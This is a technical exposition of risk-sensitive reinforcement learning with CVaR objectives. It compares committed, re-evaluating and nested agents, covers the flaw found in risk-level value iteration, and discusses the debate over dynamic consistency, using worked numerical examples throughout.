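Bäuerle and Ott's method finds the right policy, but its scores are awkward to learn from. The agent gets no score until the end of an episode, and that score is zero whenever the episode clears the threshold. Kim and Min estimate that roughly a fraction 1 − alpha of episodes clear it. At alpha = 0.1, about nine in ten episodes therefore end with a score of zero, however well or badly the agent chose.

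Episodes that never end cause a worse problem. The update rule then sets the value of a state and gap to γ times the value of the next state and gap, with no reward term. An estimate of zero everywhere satisfies this rule. Muni and colleagues prove that it is also the only bounded solution, since each update multiplies the estimates by γ, which shrinks any bounded first guess towards zero. The true values are not bounded, because the mean shortfall grows without limit as b rises. Convergence to the true values is certain only if the first guess belongs to a narrow class of functions, and they see no clear way to keep a neural network inside that class.

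Their remedy is to score each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. An agent that has a gap y and receives r immediately gets a score of

(y)⁺ − (y − r)⁺.

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the scores add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one. The starting shortfall depends only on b, so it does not affect the ranking of policies.

With b = 1 in the original two-stage example, an agent that goes right at A collects 2 immediately and scores 1 for closing its gap, but nothing for the surplus. If the agent lands in B, going left scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, a mean of 0.7, while going right scores 0. Left's advantage of 0.7 equals the difference between the two shortfalls in the table. The agent's score is therefore effectively its ordinary reward while it is below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, gains add nothing to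 the score, and losses count only if they take the agent back below.

These scores keep the values bounded, and the update now converges to the right answer from any bounded initial estimate. To compute it, Muni and colleagues restrict the gap to evenly spaced values, which lowers the resulting policy's CVaR by at most γ/(1 − γ) × 1/alpha times the spacing. At γ = 0.95 and alpha = 0.1, this is 190 times the spacing, so a tight guarantee requires a fine grid. However, each observed step can update the estimates for every gap at once, because the agent can calculate how each gap would have changed. A single training run therefore produces policies for all risk levels.

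Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small map where a simulated robot loses 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater. As alpha fell, the robot chose a longer route with fewer craters, and at low alpha it achieved a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. The problem was small enough to store every value in a table. Muni and colleagues expect the method to extend to neural networks, but have not yet tested this.

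In Kim and Min's method, the agent instead learns to predict the probability that an episode will end below the threshold, and credits each reward in proportion to that probability. This also provides a signal at every step, but the theory assumes a fixed number of steps and returns that do not cluster on single values, so it does not cover trees like the two-stage example.

### How much data the agent needs

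The gap greatly increases the number of situations the agent has to plan for. It adds much less to the amount of experience the agent needs, because the agent calculates how the gap moves and never has to learn it. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, put a figure on this for episodes of T steps. They assume that the agent can sample what happens after any action in any state, and they bound the number of samples it needs to find a policy within ε of the best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is

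S × A × T⁴ × L² / ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of ordinary states and actions, and L is the steepest slope of the function whose mean the agent optimises. The number of possible gaps does not appear.

For an agent that maximises the mean, L is 1 and the bound matches the best possible result for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the CVaR formula, the steepest slope is 1/alpha, so this general bound is 100 times larger at alpha = 0.1 and 10,000 times larger at alpha = 0.01. These are upper limits, and a CVaR agent may need less data in practice, but they suggest that caution about rare events increases the data needed far more than remembering the reward so far does.

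### Other risk measures

The same construction works for any risk measure that, like CVaR, can be written as the expected value of a function of the return, optimized over some parameter. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* applies it to variance, to entropic value at risk (a measure related to CVaR), and to objectives that combine the mean with a risk penalty. Moghimi and colleagues cover a family called optimized certainty equivalents, which includes CVaR.

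Chávez and Li consider an agent that distrusts its own probabilities and maximises its mean return under the worst distribution close to the assumed one. They show that this objective is impossible to learn with a reasonable amount of data when the measure of distance between distributions grows too slowly as an outcome's probability is inflated.

Fixing the parameter can also produce a utility function that decreases at high returns. For example, if an agent maximises the mean return minus λ times the variance, its utility for a return Z and a fixed parameter v is Z − λ(Z − v)², which falls once Z exceeds v + 1/(2λ). A committed agent with this objective could therefore try to lose reward after enough good luck early on. A committed CVaR agent never does this, because its utility is flat above b.

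### Policy gradients on whole episodes

Engineers can also avoid dynamic programming altogether. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy many times and then adjusts the parameters of the policy network in the direction that improves the objective. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, worked out this direction for all coherent risk measures. For the CVaR of returns, it is

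(1/alpha) × the mean, over all episodes, of (Z − q) × ∇log P, counting only episodes with Z < q,

where q is the alpha-quantile of the return, P is the probability of the episode under the current policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. In practice, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction alpha, and makes the actions in them less likely. The further an episode fell below q, the larger the adjustment.

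This procedure applies CVaR only to the total return of each episode and never recomputes it mid-episode, so it optimizes the committed agent's objective. However, it can only find policies that the network can represent. A network whose only input is the current state gives the same action probabilities on every visit to that state.

In the modified tree, where the agent always reaches B, suppose a memoryless network goes left at B with probability p. Its return is −2 with probability 0.01p and 0 with probability 0.1 − 0.01p. These outcomes make up exactly the worst 10%, so the CVaR is −0.2p. This is highest, at 0, when p is 0 and the network always goes right. Training on whole episodes therefore leads to the same behaviour as re-evaluating at every step, though for a different reason. A network that also receives the reward so far can reach a CVaR of 0.7. It does not need b as an input,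 because the best b for the current policy is the quantile q, which is the same for every episode at any point in training. As the policy changes, q shifts, and the network's parameters can adjust to it.

Tamar and colleagues mention this limitation in a footnote and say that adding the accumulated cost to the state is enough for CVaR. Yet Muni and colleagues find that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR still consider only policies that depend on the current state. An engineer who trains on whole-episode CVaR should therefore check the network's inputs before assuming that the result is the best committed agent. Even with the right inputs, gradient methods may stop at a local optimum, which is all Tamar and colleagues aim for.

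### Risks already borne

At B, the committed agent turns down a sure 0 for a gamble on which it could lose 2, because of a reward it can no longer get. If the episode had started at B, the agent would have taken the sure 0. This looks irrational to many decision theorists. Machina (1989) gives the best-known defence in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

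Machina replied that the standard criticism assumes consequentialism, the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Consequentialism treats the branches of a decision tree as separate, which people who reject the independence axiom already deny. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote his explanation that a risk someone has borne but that did not come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. In Machina's account, a person's later preferences are the original ones with the risks already borne taken into account. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* points out that plans and later choices then always agree.

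Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, she doesn't toss it again, even though she still has the same treat and the same two children, because the loser has already had a fair chance. The committed agent similarly remembers both the reward so far and b, which reflects what could have happened but did not.

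Gul and Lantto accept that missed risks can matter, but think that if a missed risk has neither added to nor taken away from the options someone cares about, an option that was good enough at the start should still be good enough. They call this weak consequentialism and prove that, for consistent agents with well-behaved preferences, it is equivalent to betweenness, the condition that any random mixture of two equally good lotteries is just as good as either one.

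CVaR fails this test too. At alpha = 0.1, a sure 0 and a gamble that gives −9 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise both have a CVaR of 0. A third option is to toss a coin, where tails leads to the gamble and heads leads to a choice between the gamble and the sure 0. An agent that tosses the coin and plans to gamble either way still has a CVaR of 0. If it plans to take the sure 0 after heads, the CVaR drops to −0.45, because the worst 10% of outcomes now contains 0s instead of the 1s that offset the −9. A committed agent that tosses the coin must therefore gamble after heads, even though the sure 0 was just as good at the start and is still available.

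Disappointment does not easily explain this, since the agent has not lost anything. Fairness might explain the mother's refusal to toss again, but Gul and Lantto doubt that such cases have much bearing on rational choice under risk. Philosophers remain divided. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people care about the shape of a gamble for its own sake, and not only about its outcomes, their choices over time do not show that they are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of expected utility theory and, in one chapter, argues against resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan that no longer looks best.

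A more practical objection is that an unlucky agent may gamble because of the objective it committed to at the start. With b = 1, no outcome at B is above the threshold, so minimising the mean shortfall is the same as maximising the mean. An agent designed to be cautious thus becomes risk-neutral just when things have gone badly. It would still go left at B if the bad outcome were −8 instead of −2. It would never give up a sure amount for a gamble with a lower mean, but it is no longer cautious on behalf of whoever has to live with the result.

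How serious this objection is depends on whom the episodes affect. If one owner runs thousands of episodes, going right at B reduces that owner's reward by an average of 0.7 per visit. The objection is much stronger if each episode affects a different person, as with the hospital patients in the earlier example.

The committed agent's behaviour also depends on where the episode begins. Unlike a game, a trading system that runs for years has no natural start, and moving the start date can change what the agent does today. The agent's model of the world may also turn out to be wrong, in which case the b it chose at the start may no longer match the alpha its designer intended. Recalculating b from the current state could fix this, but an agent that does so at every step is a re-evaluating agent.

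## Tracking the risk level instead, and why it can fail

A committed agent has to remember something about the past, and the reward so far is awkward to store. It can take any value, its range differs between problems, and discounting stretches the gap to the threshold at every step. The agent can instead store a risk level, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at alpha and changes during the episode. This method sometimes fails to find the best plan, although many researchers preferred it for years and believed that it did find the best one.

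### CVaR as a contest with an opponent

The CVaR at alpha is the lowest mean return that an opponent could force on the agent by changing the probabilities of outcomes within a limit. The opponent multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight between 0 and 1/alpha, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The mean is lowest when the worst fraction alpha of outcomes gets the full weight of 1/alpha and the rest get a weight of 0.

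For the plan to go right and then left in the two-stage example, with alpha = 0.1, the opponent gives the outcomes −2 and 1 a weight of 10, raising their probabilities from 0.01 and 0.09 to 0.1 and 0.9. It gives the outcome 2 a weight of 0. The mean is then 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, which is the CVaR from the earlier table.

Pflug and Pichler, in *Multistage Optimization*, proved that the opponent can do this one step at a time. Suppose the agent follows a fixed plan and reaches the next state s with probability p(s). The opponent chooses a weight w(s) for each next state, within the same limits, and then continues from whichever state comes up. The result is

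CVaR at alpha = the minimum over w of the sum over s of p(s) × w(s) × (CVaR from s at level alpha × w(s)).

When the opponent plays well, the new level, alpha × w(s), is the fraction of episodes passing through s that end up among the worst fraction alpha of all episodes. If every episode through s is that bad, the level at s is 1, and the agent should maximize its mean return from there. If only a small fraction are, the level is close to 0, and the agent should guard against the worst case. The agent therefore becomes bolder after bad luck and more cautious after good luck.

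An example that Pflug and Pichler take from Artzner and colleagues shows why the level has to change. One branch has outcomes 14, 12 and −10, and the other has 22, 22 and −20. The branches are equally likely, as are the outcomes within each. At alpha = 2/3, CVaR averages the two worst outcomes of a branch, which gives 1 in both cases. Over the whole tree, it averages the four worst outcomes, −20, −10, 12 and 14, which gives −1. An investor would therefore judge the position unacceptable today while knowing that they will find it acceptable tomorrow. The formula removes this conflict by changing the level in each branch. All three outcomes of the first branch are among the worst four, so the level there rises to 1 and the branch is worth its mean, 16/3. Only the −20 counts in the second branch, so the level falls to 1/3 and the branch is worth −20. The branches have weights 3/2 and 1/2, which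 are multiplied by their probabilities of 1/2 to give a total of 3/4 × 16/3 − 1/4 × 20 = −1, the same as the CVaR of the whole tree.

In the two-stage example, suppose again that the agent plans to go right at A and left at B. If the opponent left all the weights at 1, the level at B would stay at 0.1, where going left is worth −2, and the total would be 0.1 × −2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6. The opponent gets a lower total by giving B a weight of 10 and the outcome 2 a weight of 0. This raises the level at B from 0.1 to 1, so the agent judges B by its mean, 0.7, and the total is also 0.7. Gagne and Dayan explain that the committed agent keeps its plan because it raises its own risk level on arrival at B, where the re-evaluating agent would apply 0.1 again.

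### From evaluating a plan to finding one

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) turned the formula into an algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They added the current risk level y to the state and worked out a value V(s, y) for every combination of the two. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, call the method CVaR value iteration. Its update rule is

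V(s, y) = the maximum over actions of the minimum over w of the sum over s′ of p(s′) × w(s′) × [r + γV(s′, y × w(s′))],

where s′ is the next state, r is the reward for moving there, γ is the discount factor, and no weight may exceed 1/y. The computer can only store V for a grid of risk levels, so a designer who wants more accuracy uses a finer grid. When the agent runs, it starts with y = alpha. After each step it multiplies y by the weight of the state it has reached, and then takes the best action for its new state and level.

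The method works on the two-stage example. At B, as before, going left is better than going right once the level exceeds 0.3. At A, the opponent does best by raising the level at B to 1, which gives a value of 0.7. An agent that reaches B at that level goes left.

The agent can also track its risk level instead of remembering its reward. In the modified tree, the agent always reaches B but sometimes arrives holding 2. If it holds 2, its risk level is 0, so it guards against the worst case and goes right. Otherwise, its risk level is 1 and it goes left. These are the same choices it made when it tracked its gap to the threshold.

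The method became popular for two reasons. First, the risk level is between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid, and the same grid suits any problem. Second, the values cover every starting level, so a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every alpha. Godbout and Durand call this a massive advantage over tracking the reward so far. That seems too strong, because tracking the gap to the threshold can also give policies for every alpha.

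Other researchers built faster versions of the algorithm, extended it to agents without an exact model of their environment, and used it to plan how automated vehicles move among human drivers. All of this work relied on the claim that value iteration finds the best policy if the grid is fine enough.

### The swap

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the claim is false. Pflug and Pichler's formula is correct, and the paper gives a short new proof of it, but the formula applies to a plan already fixed. The opponent sees the plan and then chooses the weights. To find the best plan, the agent should therefore choose first, knowing that the opponent will respond.

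Value iteration reverses this order. It finds the best action in each state separately for every risk level, and the opponent then chooses the weights that determine the level. Because the agent's action can depend on that level, the agent in effect moves second. Mathematically, this swaps a maximum and a minimum. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the swap can only raise the computed value or leave it unchanged.

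The swap made no difference in the two-stage example, where both orders give 0.7. In Hau and colleagues' counterexample, alpha is 0.5 and the episode starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always receives 10.

The agent has only two deterministic plans. If it plays safe, half its episodes return 0 and half return 10, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, 20% of episodes return −50, 50% return 10 and 30% return 100. The worst half consists of all the −50s and some of the 10s, so its CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. Playing safe is therefore the better plan.

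The table shows how value iteration reaches a different figure. Each row is a weight the opponent could choose for the first state. With these probabilities, that state's risk level is half its weight. The other columns give the reweighted mean for each action and the higher of the two means, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Risk level in the first state | Play safe | Gamble | Better of the two |
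|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An opponent who knows the agent's plan chooses level 1 if the agent will play safe, which gives 0, and level 0.4 if it will gamble, which gives −14. These are the true CVaRs of the two plans. In value iteration, the opponent has to choose from the last column, where the lowest value is 4, at level 0.6. A higher level would hurt an agent committed to playing safe, and a lower level would hurt one committed to gambling, but the algorithm assumes that the agent would gamble at the higher level and play safe at the lower one.

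No real agent can do this, because an actual episode has no opponent, and an agent in the first state has one risk level and takes one action. No policy therefore has the computed value of 4. A finer grid does not help, since 4 is already the exact solution to a problem in which the two choices are made in the wrong order. Choosing between the actions at random does not help either. In many games a player can remove the disadvantage of moving first by acting at random, but the CVaR of a random mixture of two plans is never higher than the average of their separate CVaRs.

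In this example, the two actions tie at level 0.6, so whether the agent still ends up with the right policy depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the safe action, only the reported value is wrong. If it picks the gamble, the agent gets −14.

### A policy that was never best

Hau and colleagues give another example, in which the algorithm misses the best action. Again there are two equally likely starting states, and the second always gives a reward of 200. In the first, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0, a medium gamble that yields −100 or 400 with equal probability, or a large gamble with 600 at stake. Giving the large gamble a 75% chance of 600 and a 25% chance of −600 reproduces the values they report for it. The table gives the true CVaR of each plan, calculated from these numbers.

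| Action in the first state | Alpha = 0.25 | Alpha = 0.5 | Alpha = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Medium gamble | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Large gamble | −200 | 0 | 133.3 |

At alpha = 0.5, the best plan is the medium gamble, with a CVaR of 50. Value iteration never chooses it because, in the first state, the sure 0 is best at any risk level below 0.5 and the large gamble is best at any level above it. The opponent chooses a level of exactly 0.5. The algorithm then returns a value of 100, but the agent's true CVaR is 0 whichever of the other two actions it takes.

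The medium gamble is the only best plan for every alpha between 0.375 and 0.6875, so the failure is not limited to one value of alpha. Hau and colleagues also show that raising the stakes of the large gamble can increase the loss without limit, and that failures of this kind can occur at any alpha strictly between 0 and 1.

Their result contradicts two theorems in the paper by Chow and colleagues and undermines the later work that relied on them. Hau and colleagues suspect that nobody noticed the problem for so long because the formula does work for evaluating a fixed policy. Chapman and colleagues had hinted at it in 2019 and 2022, and Hau and colleagues say comments from Chow inspired their paper. Methods that track the reward so far are unaffected, since they maximise over both the policy and the threshold and involve no opponent.

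### Why value at risk escapes

Value at risk can also be broken down by risk level, and in that case the algorithm does find the best policy because the agent rather than an opponent divides up the risk.

VaR at alpha is essentially the highest target that the agent can reach while failing with probability at most alpha. The agent can divide this allowed failure probability among the next states however it likes. Suppose alpha is 0.05 in the two-stage example and the agent wants a return of at least 1. Episodes that avoid B return 2, so they never fail, and the agent can assign all of the allowed failure probability to B. It reaches B in 10% of episodes, so it can fail in half of its visits there. Going left fails in only a tenth of them, so it meets the target. If the agent went right at B, it could guarantee only 0.

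The search over ways to share the allowance and the search over policies are both maximisations, so they can be done in either order. The calculation also takes a minimum, because the agent's overall target can be no higher than the lowest target among the next states. This minimum doesn't prevent reordering the searches, because the agent chooses its action in each state separately and so gets the highest possible minimum by doing as well as it can in every state.

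The correct algorithm for VaR closely resembles an earlier one by Li and colleagues, but it repairs a technical problem. Several values can qualify as the alpha-quantile, and the formula must be consistent about which one it uses. For example, if a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median of the payoff.

The problem is worse for entropic value at risk, the relative of CVaR from the previous section. Hau and colleagues show that a published formula for it is wrong even for a fixed policy. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, at alpha = 0.75, the formula gives 1/3, but the true value is about 0.14. They give a correct formula for fixed policies, but it fails in optimisation for the same reason as the CVaR formula.

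VaR's success is of limited use to most designers of cautious agents, since VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its quantile.

### A contradiction between levels and actions

Hau and colleagues showed that the method can fail. Godbout and Durand asked which policies cause the failure and whether it can be fixed. They found that the algorithm misjudges some policies before any optimisation takes place. The formula is correct for a policy that ignores the risk level, but it can be wrong for one that uses the level, because when the opponent changes the weights, it also changes the level and therefore what the agent does.

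The three-action example at alpha = 0.5 illustrates this. Value iteration can return a policy that takes the sure 0 at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble at higher levels. The agent enters the first state with a level of 0.5, so it takes the sure 0. Half its episodes return 0 and half return 200, and the worst half are those that start in the first state. For the levels to describe this correctly, the first state needs a weight of 2 and therefore a level of 1. But at level 1 the policy would take the large gamble, and the episodes that return 0 would not occur.

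Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. Take the weights on complete episodes that give a policy's true CVaR, and try to assign a risk level to every point in every episode. The assignment must meet three conditions:

- The levels start at alpha and end at alpha times the weight of the complete episode.
- At each step, the possible next levels average out to the current one.
- At each level, the policy takes the action that the agent took in that episode.

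The algorithm evaluates the policy correctly if and only if some assignment meets all three conditions for at least one set of weights that gives the true CVaR. Otherwise, it overestimates the policy's CVaR, so maximising the computed value favours policies that the algorithm overrates.

This failure looks partly fixable. Godbout and Durand describe another policy for the same example, which takes the medium gamble at risk levels of 0.5 and above and the sure 0 at lower levels. The algorithm correctly evaluates this policy at 50, and it is the best available at alpha = 0.5. The algorithm could therefore have returned the right policy, but it chose one with a computed value of 100 and a true value of 0. A better search might avoid such policies, but Godbout and Durand leave open whether every plan has a version that the algorithm evaluates correctly. They also don't know how to recognise a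 policy whose value the algorithm overestimates without computing its true CVaR separately.

In some problems, no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every alpha. In the three-action example, the best plan is the sure 0 at alpha = 0.25, the medium gamble at 0.5 and the large gamble at 0.75. In all three cases, the correct level for the first state is 0.5. With the large gamble at alpha = 0.75, for instance, the worst three quarters of episodes include half of those that start in the first state. A policy that depends only on the state and the level would have to take three different actions in the same situation, so no algorithm can find one that is optimal at all three alphas. Godbout and Durand advise engineers to train a separate policy for each risk level they care about. They still see practical value in tracking the risk level, because its range is bounded.

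### What an engineer can check

The re-evaluating agent makes a good plan and then abandons it. An agent built by value iteration on risk levels instead follows its policy to the end, updating its risk level as the method prescribes, but that policy may not have been the best one at the start. Testing whether the agent abandons its plan would not reveal this fault, and neither would the computed value. The error is especially dangerous in a safety-critical system because the agent's bad outcomes may be much worse than the computed value indicates.

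An engineer can partly check for this failure by running the finished policy many times, averaging the worst fraction alpha of the returns, and comparing the result with the computed value. If the two figures agree, the policy is optimal, because the computed value is never lower than the best CVaR that any policy can achieve, apart from errors due to the grid. If they differ, the policy may be poor, like the one that scored 0 when 50 was available, or it may still be optimal, like the safe plan in the first counterexample, whose true CVaR was 0 while the computed value was 4, which no policy could reach.

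## Nesting one-step risk measures

Methods that track the gap or the risk level keep the CVaR of the whole episode as the objective and are designed to compute it step by step. Nesting one-step risk measures instead changes the objective so that working backwards gives the exact answer.

### Replacing the future with one number

At the last decision, the nested agent applies a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR at alpha, to the reward it is about to receive. This gives one number for each state in which that decision can arise. At the decision before, the agent adds that step's reward to the number for the next state, applies the risk measure to the result, and so on back to the start:

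value = ρ₁(r₁ + ρ₂(r₂ + … + ρ_T(r_T)))

Here ρ_t is the risk measure for step t, given the state the agent is in. With CVaR at every step and a discount factor γ, the best policy satisfies

V(s) = the maximum over actions of CVaR at alpha of [r + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. At alpha = 1, this is the standard equation for an agent that maximises its mean return.

In the two-stage example at alpha = 0.1, going left at B is worth −2 and going right is worth 0, so the agent plans to go right and B is worth 0. At A, going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to B. Its CVaR is 0, which is higher than the −4 for going left. The nested agent therefore goes right twice, like the re-evaluating agent, and Coache and colleagues point out that it does so at any alpha up to 0.3. However, the re-evaluating agent applies CVaR at A to the full distribution of returns, while the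 nested agent uses only the value it has already computed for B. The nested agent therefore values the plan to go right and then left at −2, although the plan's static CVaR is 0.7.

The nested agent has no reason to abandon its plan. If one action at B has a higher value than another, using the higher value in the calculation at A can't lower the result, because CVaR never falls when an outcome improves. The best action at B is therefore part of a best plan at A. Like the re-evaluating agent, the nested agent needs no added memory, and it doesn't even need the distribution of later returns.

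Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that time-consistent evaluations must have this form, and *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* restates his conditions. A stream of zeros must be worth zero, a stream that is at least as good as another in every case must be worth at least as much, and a reward already known must add exactly its own amount to the value. Suppose that tomorrow the agent will value its remaining rewards at v, which depends on what happens by then. A stream that pays v tomorrow and nothing afterwards will also be worth v tomorrow in every case, so a time-consistent agent must value the two streams equally today. It can therefore replace the remaining rewards with a single payment of v tomorrow.

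Shapiro and Li note an exception to the claim that nested plans stay optimal at later stages. CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail, so a plan can be optimal at the start and still contain a bad later choice. Suppose that in the two-stage example the reward of 2 comes from a state where the agent can choose between 2 and 3. At alpha = 0.1, the value at A depends only on B, so a plan that takes the 2 ties with one that takes the 3. Working backwards avoids this problem because it picks the best action in every state, but training a policy only on its value at the start can leave the choice of 2 in place.

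### The case for nesting

Advocates of nesting usually begin by criticizing static measures. Coache and Jaimungal object that a static measure treats the return as a single random quantity, regardless of how it accumulates over time. A nested measure reassesses the risk whenever new information arrives. Its value at any moment is the guaranteed amount the agent would accept then in place of the remaining return.

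*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) cites a portfolio problem by Rudloff, Street and Valladão in which a static measure makes a risk-averse investor act as if risk-neutral at intermediate stages. The committed agent does the same at B, where it maximises the mean. A nested agent is as cautious after bad luck as it was before, which matters to anyone affected by the result. Its policy also doesn't depend on when the episode started, so it avoids the committed agent's difficulty with systems that run for years.

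Another argument for nesting is that the model may be wrong. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes a close connection between nested measures and robust dynamic programming, which plans for the worst set of transition probabilities within some limit. Under nested CVaR, the opponent from the previous section can multiply transition probabilities by up to 1/alpha at every step, whatever it changed earlier. An engineer who fears that every transition probability could be wrong by a factor of up to 10, independently of the others, therefore has a direct reason to nest CVaR at alpha = 0.1.

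### Learning a nested policy

A single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of a mean, but it does not show what the worst tenth of possible outcomes look like. Coache and Jaimungal therefore simulate a batch of extra transitions from every state the agent visits. One neural network, the critic, learns the nested value of each state from these batches, while another, the actor, learns the policy, and training alternates between the two. The method covers convex risk measures, a class that includes the coherent ones but also allows measures under which doubling a position can more than double its risk.

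A test of the method used a simulated trader who buys and sells one asset over five periods, while the asset's price tends to return to a fixed level. A risk-neutral trader sold whenever the price was above that level and bought whenever it was below. A trader with nested CVaR at alpha = 0.2 waited for larger deviations. Across 30,000 simulated episodes, its final wealth varied less and it had fewer large losses. This shows that the method produces cautious behaviour, but not that nesting was needed, since the comparison did not include a committed agent.

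Simulating extra transitions takes a lot of computation, and Coache and colleagues note that it may be impossible in financial markets or medical trials, where nobody can return to a past state and sample again. Their later method learns from complete episodes alone. It uses a scoring function whose average is best when a pair of predictions equals the true VaR and CVaR. One network predicts the VaR, another predicts the difference between the VaR and the CVaR, and training adjusts both to improve the score. Errors can still build up, because the estimate for each period uses the estimates for later ones.

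*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* instead replaces the one-step measure with one that is easy to estimate, such as the expected value of the worst of N sampled outcomes. With N = 2, the worse of two draws from the gamble at B is 1 with probability 0.81 and −2 otherwise, so the gamble's value is 0.43. An agent that nests this measure would therefore follow the committed agent's plan of going right and then left, and would never abandon it. How cautious a nested agent is depends heavily on the measure its designer chooses.

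Yu and Shen adapted deep Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of each action, to an objective that differs from the plain nested one. They apply a mix of mean and CVaR to each immediate reward, given the history so far, then average the result over the states the agent might be in and add up the steps. They prove that this objective is time-consistent and that the learning rule converges. The network needs an extra input, a threshold like b that the agent chooses one step ahead for the next reward.

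Both test problems were very small. In a chain of ten states, each step offered a choice between a reward with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 4 and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. The risk-neutral agent came to favour the reward with the higher mean, while every version that gave CVaR some weight favoured the steadier one. In a seven-state random walk, the risk-averse versions headed for the exit with the steadier reward, while the risk-neutral one wavered between the two exits even though one had a clearly higher mean.

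Averaging over states has a drawback that these tests don't show. Suppose a step gives no reward but has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the agent is certain to lose 100. No immediate reward is uncertain, so Yu and Shen's objective gives this a value of −10, which is the mean. A plain nested agent at alpha = 0.1 would value it at −100. The averaging prevents risk from accumulating from one step to the next, but it also makes the agent risk-neutral about any loss that becomes certain one step before it occurs.

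### Risk on top of risk

Gagne and Dayan extended their two-stage example to show how risk-averse a plain nested agent can become. Whichever action the agent takes at B, it now moves to a new state, D, with probability 0.1. From D, it moves to another state, E, with probability 0.1; otherwise the episode ends with an outcome of 0. At E, the outcome is −5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The probability of losing 5 is therefore 0.001 from B and 0.0001 from A, where the agent doesn't yet know whether it will reach B.

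At alpha = 0.1, the nested agent works backwards as follows:

1. The worst 10% of outcomes at E is the loss of 5, so E is worth −5.
2. The worst 10% of outcomes at D is the move to E, so D is worth −5.
3. The worst 10% of outcomes at B is the move to D, so B is worth −5 whichever action the agent takes.
4. The worst 10% of outcomes after going right at A is the move to B, so going right is worth −5.

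The agent therefore goes left and takes a sure loss of 4. Going right twice would have given it a mean return of about 1.8, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a return below −4, in which case it would get −5. The new branch barely affects the other agents. The static CVaR of going right twice is −0.005, and the committed and re-evaluating agents still go right at A.

The result arises because the opponent's limit applies to each step rather than to the whole episode. With a single limit for the episode, the opponent could multiply the probability of the loss by at most 10, from 0.0001 to 0.001. The nested agent's opponent can multiply by 10 at each of four steps, which raises the probability to 1. A loss that occurs only after n bad steps, each with a probability of at least alpha, gets full weight however large n is.

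The example is finely tuned, since every bad step has a probability of exactly 0.1. At alpha = 0.11, going right twice is worth about −3.2 and the agent no longer goes left. A designer can reduce the compounding by raising alpha, but the right correction depends on how many risky steps lie ahead, which varies between paths.

Compounding can occur without rare disasters. If the rewards at different steps are independent, the nested value is the sum of the one-step CVaRs, so a high reward at one step never offsets a low reward at another. In Yu and Shen's chain, which uses alpha = 0.05, the CVaR of one risky reward is about −5.75 and that of one safe reward is about 1.79. A nested agent therefore takes the safe reward at every step, however long the chain. But the mean of the total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to the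 square root of that number. Without discounting, always taking the risky reward has the better static CVaR once the chain has about 260 steps. In a chain that long, the nested agent gives up an average of half a point per step to avoid a risk that has largely averaged out.

### When the news arrives

Nesting does not always make an agent more cautious. Suppose alpha = 0.2 and the agent faces a lottery with no decisions. It loses 50 with probability 0.1. Otherwise it enters a second draw, where it loses 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9.

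Over the whole lottery, the agent loses 100 with probability 0.09, 50 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.81. The static CVaR is (0.09 × −100 + 0.1 × −50 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.2 = −70. The nested calculation starts with the second draw, which is worth (0.1 × −100 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = −50. Both outcomes of the first draw are then worth −50, so the nested CVaR of the lottery is −50.

If the agent could pay 60 to avoid the lottery, the committed and re-evaluating agents would both pay and the nested agent would refuse. Gagne and Dayan suggest viewing the re-evaluating agent as somewhere between the other two. That fits their examples, but here the nested agent is the least cautious of the three.

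A lottery's value changes if the agent receives information in a different order. The rows of the table have the same final probabilities and differ only in what the agent learns first.

| What the agent learns first | Static CVaR | Nested value |
|---|---|---|
| The exact loss | −70 | −70 |
| Whether the loss is 50 | −70 | −50 |
| Whether the loss is 100 | −70 | −60.1 |
| Whether there is any loss | −70 | −95 |

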